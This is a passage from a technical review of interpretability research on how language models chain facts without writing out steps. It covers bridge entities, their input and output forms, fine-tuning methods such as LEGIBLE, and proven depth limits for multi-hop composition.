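The readable intermediate results seem to affect the output. In one test, the researchers took a hidden state from a run translating a different word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run translating into Spanish. The score of the original answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the Spanish translation of the other word's antonym rose by 0.20. The Spanish run had evidently translated an antonym from the German run. The same kind of insertion had smaller effects in tasks about companies, but the effects were larger in examples with a readable intermediate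 result than in examples without one.

The evidence for direct processing is weaker because it rests on not detecting an intermediate answer. The logit lens can miss information, and this study used it to check only for the first token of each name. The prompts may also favour direct processing. They never mention a director, whereas "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" names both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the steps unnamed to avoid pushing the model towards composing them.

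### Several possible bridges at once

A model can also work with several possible bridges at the same time. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as what the country's calling code is. After the middle layers, the logit lens scores of several countries rose together, then fell as the scores of possible final answers rose.

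To relate the two, the researchers put the scores of 117 countries at a given layer into a vector c and the scores of the possible answers in the last layer into a vector a. For each type of question, they fitted a matrix Q:

a ≈ Q c

The matrix is the same for every celebrity, so all information about the person has to come through c. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, this map explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores. The highest-scoring countries also tended to have the highest-scoring matching answers. The same pattern appeared for invented people, about whom the models had no facts to recall.

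Shalev and colleagues conclude that the second step operates on all the candidate countries at once. This would not save any layers, because the countries must still be available before the answers that depend on them, but it would let a model carry its uncertainty about the country through to the answer. The researchers did not test whether changing the country scores changes the answers. A model might instead associate the person separately with each country and each calling code, although they argue that the matching order of the two lists makes this less likely.

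### A chain and a direct path in the same answer

In the Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chain and a direct path both contribute to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the prompt in which the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any input, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. In simplified form, the result is:

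```
Dallas  ──> Texas ──────────┐
                            ├──> Austin
capital ──> say a capital ──┘

Dallas  ─────────────────────────> Austin
```

The upper path has two steps. First, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these features then lead to "Austin". The lower path connects Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this shortcut reasoning. It could come from similar sentences that the model memorized in training.

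The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the real model by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital. Identifying the state and preparing to name a capital are therefore largely independent, so a model can do both in parallel even within a chain of reasoning.

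The swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento" used California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Some swaps involving places that are not US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence for the chain, but it doesn't show how much the direct path contributes in an ordinary run. The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. This pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing Texas from the computation, and a strong enough push could override a direct path that normally contributes a lot.

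It is also unclear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another.

### Several routes to a single fact

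Separate contributions also add up when a model recalls just one fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Because sublayer outputs add up, the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they could also separate what came from the subject from what came from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution:

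- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and favour facts about it, such as Italy or Rome.
- Relation heads read from "country" and favour many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both and combine the two effects.
- MLPs also favour many answers of the requested type.

Each contribution may be too weak or too unspecific to settle the answer, but they overlap on the right one. Some made-up scores illustrate this:

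| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added from the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Added from the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject heads sometimes retrieve facts that are irrelevant to the question. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still promotes "basketball". The relation heads hardly depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the most important ones, performance did not fall on average. The features for naming a capital in the Dallas example similarly promote capitals in general, and the features for Texas determine which one.

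Geva and colleagues described how attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's state. These results add that, in Pythia, this extraction is one of several effects that together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their prompts were short and handwritten, and they kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

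The routes can also differ in where the lookup happens. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found lookups both at the name and at the last token in experiments on four models fine-tuned on new facts about actors who appeared in films together. When only the last token gets the fine-tuned weights, the name goes through a model that wasn't trained on the new fact, so the lookup has to happen at the end of the prompt.

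With the fine-tuned weights at both positions, the model placed the right actor among its five most likely tokens almost as often as the fully fine-tuned model did. Using those weights only at the other positions left accuracy near zero. Lookup at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In Gemma and Llama 3, it relied mainly on the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and on the weights that write the attention output into the hidden state.

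This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning can make a new fact available in the upper layers, where multi-step reasoning needs it. But the prompts named the actor and required only a single fact, so they can't show whether an unstated bridge entity would trigger the same lookup.

For dated facts, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010, Niwa and colleagues measured how closely the effects of the two routes add up. One route runs through the state at his name, and the other goes straight from the year to the last token. The researchers blocked attention to the year from all later positions except the ones they were testing. They then measured the model's preference for the right club over one from another year. The gain G is the increase in this preference compared with a run where no later position could read the year. If the effects simply add up, then:

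G(name only) + G(last token only) = G(both)

In three of the four models, the two sides differed by less than 5%. In the fourth, the sum was 7% too low. Together, the two routes provided 69% to 90% of the gain the model gets when every position can read the year. In 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one route helped, each route helped on its own.

The balance depended on the kind of fact. The route through the name provided 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political and other positions that a person held, but only 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. The kinds of fact that relied more on each route were largely the same across models, so the balance seems to reflect the facts themselves more than the peculiarities of one model.

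The direct route depends almost entirely on the MLPs at the last token. Niwa and colleagues took the attention signal that the last token receives from one year and added it to a run with another year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in preference. When they prevented those MLPs from responding, the added signal recovered at most 1%.

All the prompts were in English and put the year before the name. If the year came after the name, the state at the name could not include the year, so of the two routes, only the direct one would remain.

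### Comparing two facts

In these cases, a model retrieves one fact by several routes. Comparing two people's ages requires two facts, and the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained retrieved them in parallel in the same layers. It is less clear whether pretrained models do the same. Biran, Feng, Zahedi and their colleagues used interventions to study chains of facts rather than comparisons, while Allen-Zhu and Li tested comparisons in GPT-4 only by checking its answers. None of them used patching to look for the comparison circuit in a pretrained model.

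In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 to compare the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, which is close to guessing. It could state these people's birth dates correctly 99% of the time, and in the examples they show, it compared the dates correctly when it wrote them out first. They suggest that accuracy was lower for the shorter period because there were fewer relevant training examples. But birth dates within one decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

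GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its errors don't show whether it looked up the dates in parallel. It may have retrieved both and failed to compare them, or it may not have had the years in a usable form. The second possibility fits another result from Allen-Zhu and Li's small models. A model that could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", sometimes failed when asked only for the year. In its training text, the year always came after the month and day, and the model had apparently learned to produce it only after them. Such a model could start both lookups at once and still have no years to compare.

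Pretrained models have some of the necessary mechanisms. Google DeepMind's work on athletes implies that Pythia can start looking up facts at two names in the same early layers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* covers the comparison step, but only for numbers already in the prompt.

To find the whole circuit, researchers could use a question such as "Who was born earlier, A or B?" and replace the middle-layer state at A with the corresponding state for someone born in a different year. If the model retrieves the years independently and then compares them, the year readable at B should stay the same, and the answer should change whenever the new year reverses the order. Repeating the test at B would show whether the model uses both years. The people would need to be about equally well known, since the model might otherwise base its answer on how often each name appeared in its training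 data.

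## Passing the intermediate result to the second lookup

Even when both facts in a chain are stored in suitable layers, a model can fail because the second lookup cannot use the first one's result. When a model learns that Barack's wife is Michelle, training rewards it for writing "Michelle". When it learns that Michelle was born in 1964, the lookup starts from her name in the prompt. In a chain, the result of the first lookup has to stand in for that name. But nothing in the two training sentences makes the hidden state that produces "Michelle" resemble the one the model builds when it reads her name.

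An entity can therefore have an output form, the state that makes the model write its name, and an input form, the state that results from reading that name. If the model fails to combine two facts, the upper layers may lack a copy of the second fact, or the bridge entity may reach them in the wrong form. Researchers have tested both explanations by fine-tuning pretrained models on new facts and by training small models from scratch.

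### Teaching a pretrained model two new facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about invented people. Each of 693 chains links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once in written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts, which makes them out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. The researchers phrased every question in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples. After training, they asked the model the two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

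All four models recalled the single facts and did well when they could write out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability they gave to the right city. Throughout training, it stayed about the same as the probability for a city picked at random from the other answers.

Given Wang and colleagues' results, this failure is to be expected, because the model never practised using the held-out facts as second hops. The training data also did little to encourage chaining. Each bridge entity appears in two single facts and at most one training chain, whereas the small transformers learned to chain from data with 7.2 chains per fact. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this difference but doubt that ordinary pretraining text has a high ratio of chains to facts either.

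### Forcing the facts into the right layers

With randomly placed facts, about half of the chains should work if layer order were the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues also controlled the order directly. They trained Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages:

1. Layers 0 to 12 learn the first-hop facts, such as Russ's spouse.
2. Layers 12 to 24 learn the second-hop facts, such as Hay's birthplace.
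3. All layers train on the two-hop questions.

During the first two stages, they froze all the other layers. They went through the sequence twice so that the model would not forget what it had learned. Direct answers to the held-out questions still did not improve. Their loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Training the two facts into layers in the right order is therefore not enough. But the test does not show that the form of the intermediate result was the only problem. Training in stages lowered accuracy on the single facts, so the model could no longer recall both facts in some chains. Hay may also not be available by layer 12, even though training changed only layers 0 to 12, because the frozen layers above may complete the lookup. And layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that named Hay, so they may have learned to retrieve it only from the input form.

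Balesni and colleagues then tried to make the bridge explicit in the middle of the model. They added a second loss at layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version trained the state there to decode to "Hay" under the logit lens. The other trained it to be similar to the input embedding of the token "Hay". Neither version raised accuracy on the held-out chains.

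On the training questions, both losses fell to their targets. On held-out questions, the states at layer 10 were hardly closer to the right bridge than expected by chance. The model had learned to produce the required state for particular people without learning to look up spouses in general. The experiment therefore does not show whether the second lookup would have worked if the bridge had been there. Balesni and colleagues also note that neither loss rewards the model for using the bridge afterwards.

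They suspect that the problem comes from the bridge's two roles. The model learns separately to produce "Hay" as an answer and to look up a city starting from "Hay", and the state that works for one task may not work for the other. Writing the name out avoids this problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

### Facts that appear together, and facts the model already knows

Llama can combine the same kind of invented facts under easier conditions. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain into the same training document, Llama answered some held-out two-hop questions directly. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with the facts from ten other chains.

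Neither result requires two lookups in the weights. If "Showing" follows "Russ" in a document, the model can learn to predict the city from Russ. If both facts are in the prompt, the model can retrieve them through attention. The researchers also put other text between the two facts in the training documents. Remarks about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference, but facts about other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the right city a slightly higher probability than a random one.

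A stricter test for shortcuts combines a new fact with one from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small sets of facts that link fictional people to real things. For example, one new fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and the model had learned in pretraining who created Scala. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real things. When it had to answer directly, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language.

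Part of that 20% may come from guessing. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi tested Llama 3 8B on a version of the same benchmark with 18 sets. The model scored 8% before it had learned anything about these people and 17% after fine-tuning. Still, accuracy roughly doubled, and the model could not have seen the two facts combined anywhere, so it must have connected them itself.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one known fact makes such a difference and did not explain why. Both explanations can account for it. Pretraining may have stored facts about Scala in upper layers as well as lower ones. It has also given Scala a well-developed input form, while "Hay" was an ordinary word until fine-tuning made it a person's name. Feng and colleagues made new facts usable as second hops by training only OLMo's last eight layers, but they too used real cities as bridges and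 first-hop facts that the model had already learned.

### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

Shi examined the form of the bridge directly, in models that already knew the second fact. The test uses 213 questions from MQuAKE, each replacing a real first-hop fact with a false one. For example, the model learns that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then must name the official language of her country of citizenship. The correct answer is now Latvian, but the fine-tuning never mentions Latvia's official language.

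Three models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and 86% to 91% of the second-hop facts, but each answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. They had scored 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original, true facts. In 25% to 56% of the errors, depending on the model and the method, the model gave the bridge entity it had just learned instead of the final answer. For example, when asked for Lipnitskaya's official language, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answered "Latvia".

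To see what the model had at the bridge, Shi compared two hidden states from the same layer:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge in the test question. The vector e is the original model's state at the end of "This is about Latvia", which serves as Latvia's input form. The table gives results for layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. CaKE is an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, and LEGIBLE is Shi's method.

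| | Median distance to the new entity | Closer to the new entity than to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.70 | 23% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.79 | 38% |
| CaKE | 0.82 | 37% |
| LEGIBLE | 0.16 | 100% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model could output that Lipnitskaya was Latvian, but in most questions the hidden state at the bridge still resembled the original country more than Latvia. Practice questions did not help, and CaKE was about as accurate as plain fine-tuning on the 213 questions.

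Patching confirmed that this state causes many of the errors. Shi replaced it with the input form of the new entity at one layer and changed nothing else. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy had been 21% to 28%, depending on how Shi had taught the facts, and patching raised it to 54% or 55%. Accuracy reached 35% to 45% in Llama 3 8B and 45% to 51% in Qwen3 8B. It was at most 20% when Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one. So the fine-tuned models could still do many of the second lookups when the right entity was in place.

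The layer matters as well as the form, since inserting the entity in late layers did not help. In the unedited Qwen2.5, inserting it in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy on other questions from 6% to about 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the entity.

### Training the bridge to match its input form

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the input form at the bridge while it learns the new fact. For the fact about Lipnitskaya, the steps are:

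1. Run the original model on "This is about Latvia" and record the state e at the last token of "Latvia", after layer t.
2. Run the model in training on a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" and take the state h at its last token, after the same layer.
3. Adjust the weights so that h moves towards e, while the model also trains on the new fact as ordinary text.

The complete loss is:

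L = L_text + w (L_read + L_keep), with L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss on the sentence that states the fact and six paraphrases of it. L_read is the distance defined above, averaged over four descriptions of the bridge. L_keep applies the same formula to three other people's citizenships, with their original states as targets, to prevent training from changing everyone's citizenship to Latvian. The weight w is 3. Layer t is the layer by which the model has mostly finished reading the bridge, such as layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. Training includes no two-hop questions.

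| Model | Plain fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE | Same chains with the original facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 27% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 34% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 31% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 42% | 78% | 61% |

The scoring is lenient because an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output for either of two phrasings. Under a stricter rule that rejects outputs containing the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50% in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 15% for plain fine-tuning and 35% for the original facts. Accuracy was 69% on questions that contained none of the trained descriptions, so the method does not depend on repeating them.

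All four models did better with the new facts than with their own. The comparison is not quite even because the second facts differ, and the language of Latvia may be easier or harder for a model than that of Russia. Shi therefore also used LEGIBLE to teach Qwen2.5 7B the original facts again, which added no information. Accuracy on these chains rose from 54% to 67%, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. The model's own facts evidently have the same weakness to some degree.

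Shi also compared different target states while keeping the loss and the layer the same. Accuracy on the 213 questions was only 22% or 23% when the target was the vector that makes the model write the entity's name, and 25% to 27% when it was the vector for the name at the model's input. Balesni and colleagues had tried two similar targets. A state from a prompt in which the model was about to copy the name worked fairly well, with 49% to 67% accuracy. A state that prepares an output can therefore still work for the second lookup, provided it also carries what the model represents when it processes text about the entity.

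LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the benchmark of fictional people and real things from 17% to 49%. The model could answer 67% of the questions that named the real thing. Training with losses modelled on those of Balesni and colleagues gave an accuracy of at most 22%, even though Shi applied these losses to the same facts that were in the test.

The repair helps only the facts it is applied to. When Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation in this way, chains that used the relation's other facts did not improve. A linear map from bridge states to input forms, fitted on half of a set of authors, did not help with the other half. The models did not learn a general way to convert one form into the other. Editing also damaged other knowledge. After a LEGIBLE edit, Qwen2.5 7B retained only 66% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% after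 plain fine-tuning.

### Moving states between layers

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught six Qwen and Llama models new facts from biomedical and academic databases, then tested them on questions that chain two of these facts, such as which drug targets the protein that an embryo expresses. After fine-tuning on the biomedical facts, the models recalled about 99% of them but correctly answered only 8% to 18% of the two-fact questions.

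The models did much better when asked which protein is a carrier for both of two drugs, answering 77% to 87% correctly. That question needs two independent lookups, but it is also easier because the answer is the same word the models learned to give for each drug separately.

The researchers then copied the state at the first entity's name from one layer to another within the same question. With the best pair of layers, accuracy on chains in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying states from an unrelated fact raised it to only 19.4%. The most useful states came from early or late layers and helped when inserted into middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the needed information in layers that the model does not draw on when reasoning.

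As with back-patching, these gains are upper bounds. Moving a late state down gives the middle layers different content and also lets them process that content again, so it could compensate for a missing copy as well as for a wrong form. Moving an early state up skips layers, so it adds no processing. Its success suggests that the skipped layers ordinarily make the state less useful.

Dai and colleagues turned this into a training method that pulls the state halfway up the model towards the state three-quarters of the way up. The method nearly doubled accuracy on chains in two small Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two small Llama models. When Shi tried it on the 213 questions, it did worse than plain fine-tuning in all three models. In Llama 3 8B, it also destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge that Shi tested. The two sets of results can both be right because Shi's questions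 join a new fact to a familiar one, and a later state of Lipnitskaya's name need not resemble the input form of Latvia.

### Models trained from scratch

In the models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, teaching OOD facts to the upper layers as hidden states repaired many of the chains that end in such facts. Those hidden states came from chains, so the upper layers learned each fact in the form that a chain delivers. The repair therefore doesn't show whether the chains had failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact or because the intermediate result arrived in a form that the second lookup couldn't use.

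A variant of the experiment comes closer to doing so. After each pass through the ordinary training data, Zhang and colleagues also fed the plain token vectors of each single fact into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to give the answer. The upper half of the model thus learned all the facts, including the OOD ones, but from plain token vectors. In another version, they removed the single facts from the ordinary data and taught them separately to the lower and upper halves.

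| Training | ID fact, then OOD fact | OOD fact, then ID fact | OOD fact, then OOD fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | almost 0% | over 80% | almost 0% |
| Also teaching the upper half from token vectors | almost 100% | about 6% | about 4% |
| Teaching each half separately from token vectors | high | 25% | 15% |

The first column supports the idea that the upper layers lacked a copy of the OOD fact. Under standard training, the bridge reached those layers in a form that worked for other chains, but the layers had never learned the fact. After they learned it, nearly every chain worked.

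The low scores in the other two columns are probably due to the form of the bridge. In the second row, the upper layers had learned every fact they needed, but only ID facts had served as first hops in training chains. Those chains could teach the lower layers to produce a bridge that the upper layers could use, and bridges from OOD facts had no such training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that teaching the upper layers the same facts in two ways interfered with the match between the bridge and the form those layers could use. The improvement in the third row supports this.

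Ye and colleagues found that states for the same bridge become more alike during training, and patching in the standard model supports this. Zhang and colleagues took a chain that the model had learned and replaced the bridge's state with the same entity's state from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model could use replacements from ID facts, and later still from OOD facts. Models can thus learn a common representation of an entity without a special loss, but they need chains to do it.

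### Training a model to repeat the bridge

A third kind of example might connect the two forms if single facts do not. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models from scratch on single facts and on examples they call identity bridges, in which a bridge entity is both the input and the answer. The training data contained no chains.

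Without the identity examples, the models failed on chains. When the researchers took the state that follows a first-hop fact and inserted it in place of the bridge's name in a second-hop question, the model could not answer. With the identity examples, models in the simplest setting answered nearly all chains correctly. When only some bridge entities had such examples, accuracy closely tracked the proportion that did.

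At first sight, this supports mismatched form over missing copies, because nobody taught the upper layers any facts separately. But the models do not appear to carry out two lookups. Lin and colleagues found that even a network with a single layer can solve the task. In that network, every input token adds its own row of scores for the possible answers:

score(answer) = W(a, answer) + W(r1, answer) + W(r2, answer)

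The row for a bridge b has high scores for b itself, from the identity example, and for its answer c, from the second-hop fact. The row for a subject a must have a high score for b. Gradient descent favours solutions in which rows share the same pattern, so the row for a also gets a high score for c, which links the subject directly to the answer. When the question includes r2, which raises the scores of answers of the right type, c scores highest.

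For the simplest setting, Lin and colleagues prove that this network succeeds on large data sets that include the identity examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) contains a similar proof for another simplified model. Without identity examples, the model's representations of the bridge as an output and as an input stay nearly perpendicular, even after it has learned both facts.

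A direct link between subject and answer is enough when each subject has one possible answer. When subjects had up to nine first-hop relations, accuracy fell in the one-layer network, GPT-2 and three newer designs. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. With either change, the states for a described bridge and a named one also became more alike, which would suit a real second lookup. Each entity in Wang and colleagues' data has 20 facts, so a direct link would be much less useful there.

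Lin and colleagues found signs of direct links in fine-tuned language models too. After training on single facts, a model that answered a two-hop question correctly had usually also raised the probability of the answer for a prompt that left out the first relation. Some success after fine-tuning may therefore come from association. Association is a less likely explanation for LEGIBLE, because putting the old entity back at the bridge lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy considerably.

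### Missing copies or the wrong form?

Both explanations hold in models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues found that some chains fail when the upper layers have not learned the second fact, and others fail when those layers have learned it but the bridge comes from a source the model has not practised using. Johnston and colleagues' storage measurements are also consistent with the model storing two copies of each fact, which a mismatch alone would not predict.

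The cause is still unclear for two new facts in a pretrained model. Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the order of the facts and, in a separate experiment, the form of the bridge, but the second correction did not take effect on the test questions. Shi's patching test could help identify the cause. If inserting the model's state for "Hay" into a question about Russ's spouse produced the right city, the cause would be the form. If the insertion failed at every layer, even though the model could give the city when asked about Hay by name, a missing copy would be more likely.

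MQuAKE includes cases where both facts are new, and models trained with LEGIBLE answered 85% to 89% of them correctly. But in these cases, the answer is a word the model has just learned to write. Shi trained a separate set of weights for each case, so the model could often succeed by giving that word as the answer to any related question. Even plain fine-tuning scored 81% to 89% on questions whose answer was the new word.

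When only the first fact is new, much of the failure occurs because the intermediate result is in the wrong form for the second lookup. Replacing one state at the bridge repaired many of the answers, so the models must already have had the second facts in layers that could use them. Pretraining had apparently put those facts there, which training on single facts failed to do in the small models.

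Pretrained models can still lack copies of the second fact when it is new. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a method that writes a fact into early MLP layers at the subject's name. The models answered 30% to 58% of the chains, depending on the model, when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 6% to 12% when it was the second. The edit takes effect in early layers when the question names the subject, but a bridge that the question doesn't name emerges too late to trigger it.

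## How many chained steps a given depth allows

Even if a model has stored every fact in the layers where a chain needs it, and every lookup delivers its result in a usable form, a long chain can still fail because the model runs out of layers. The number of hops that fit into a given depth depends on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights. If they are in the prompt, a transformer can in principle follow a chain of eight facts in three rounds of lookups, and a chain of a thousand in ten. If they are in the weights, experiments so far suggest that each additional hop needs about one more layer, although nobody has proved that a model cannot do better.

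### Doubling the reach with facts in the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a company: A reports to B, B to C, and so on up to I. The model must name the person eight levels above A. A model that climbs one level per layer needs eight layers, but pointer doubling, a standard technique in parallel computing, needs only three rounds.

At the start, each person's position holds a pointer to that person's direct boss. In each round, every position goes to the position it points to and takes over the pointer it finds there. If next(m, x) is the person m levels above x, the rule is:

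next(2m, x) = next(m, next(m, x))

| | A points to | C points to | E points to | G points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F | H |
| After round 1 | C | E | G | I |
| After round 2 | E | G | I | |
| After round 3 | I | | | |

The reach grows from one level to two, four and eight. The computation at E's position doesn't depend on the question being about A, because every position does the same computation in advance. In a language model, though, each position receives information only from positions to its left, so this works only if the prompt states E's boss before A's.

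In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied k-hop induction, a task in which every pointer leads to an earlier position in the sequence. For one hop, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and outputs the letter that followed it. For two hops, it repeats the search from the position of that following letter. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the current letter is the final "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

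For any k, a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can provably follow k chained steps, or hops, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with the length of the text. Five layers are therefore enough for eight hops, and eleven for a thousand.

They also give evidence that a much shallower model could not perform k-hop induction, but this evidence depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns many computers that exchange messages in rounds, each with room for only a small part of a network of N nodes. According to the conjecture, they need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Sanford and colleagues show that such computers can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for k-hop induction would refute the conjecture.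 The lower bound also assumes that the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k, and that each number has about log N bits of precision.

Small transformers learned the task with about the predicted depth. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four-layer models handled up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models all 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate pointers in the theoretical construction.

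Other architectures cannot take this shortcut as efficiently. A recurrent network such as Mamba needs either k layers or a width that grows with the length of the text. A one-layer transformer can make up for its lack of depth by writing out steps, but it has to write at least k of them unless it is very wide.

A model with enough layers may still not learn to use them. In a later part of their series, from November 2026, Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt contained people's birth years and a statement that one person was born in the same year as another. When asked directly for the first person's year, most models did little better than guessing, although they could retrieve a single stated year almost perfectly.

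### Proved limits on composing functions

Two further results concern facts in the prompt and do not rely on a conjecture, but they do limit the size of the model. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?", where the prompt lists the mothers and professions of n people. They prove that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

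H (d + 1) p < n log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the precision of each number in bits.

The proof compares the number of bits the layer must pass on with the number it can pass on. Within one layer, information from the list of professions must reach John's position before his mother's identity is available there, so that information has to be enough for every possible mother. Describing an arbitrary list of n professions takes n log₂ n bits, but the attention heads can deliver only H(d + 1)p bits.

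With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is about 66,000 bits, enough for about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, at least one answer in six would be wrong on average. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the model can then search the list for the mother it has already found. Peng and colleagues suspect deeper models have a similar weakness, but their proof does not cover them.

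Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit for deeper models. Their task applies L functions in a row, and nearly all of them need an additional input from the question at the end of the prompt. In simplified form:

i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = f₃(w₂, i₂), and so on

The prompt first describes the functions, starting with the last one, and only then gives the inputs w₁, w₂ and so on. A model that reads from left to right therefore cannot work out later steps in advance, because the positions that describe the functions have no access to these inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that L layers are not enough if

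H d p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a small model can solve the task. So can a model with a single layer that writes out L steps.

In an encoder, a transformer in which every position can read every other, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. Reading order accounts for the difference, because an encoder's positions can read the additional inputs and start on later steps early.

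This theorem makes no useful prediction for models of realistic size. With the same 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits, H × d × p is 65,536. Even for L = 1, the condition then applies only to prompts of at least about 10⁷⁷ tokens, and deeper models would need far longer ones. The theorem does show that, for a fixed number of layers and a long enough prompt, having one layer too few can mean that computing a simple chain requires a much larger H × d × p.

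### A learned search through a tree

Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer model, with one attention head per layer, that combines step-by-step lookups with parallel work. The prompt lists the connections in a tree of 16 nodes and gives one leaf as the goal, and the model has to write the path from the root to that leaf. Getting the first step right requires working out the rest of the path. After training on 150,000 random trees, the model solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

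The model works backwards from the goal, a strategy called backward chaining:

1. In the first layer, the position of each child node receives the name of its parent, and the last position in the prompt receives the name of the goal.
2. In each further layer, the last position finds the node it has reached, reads the name of that node's parent and moves up one level.

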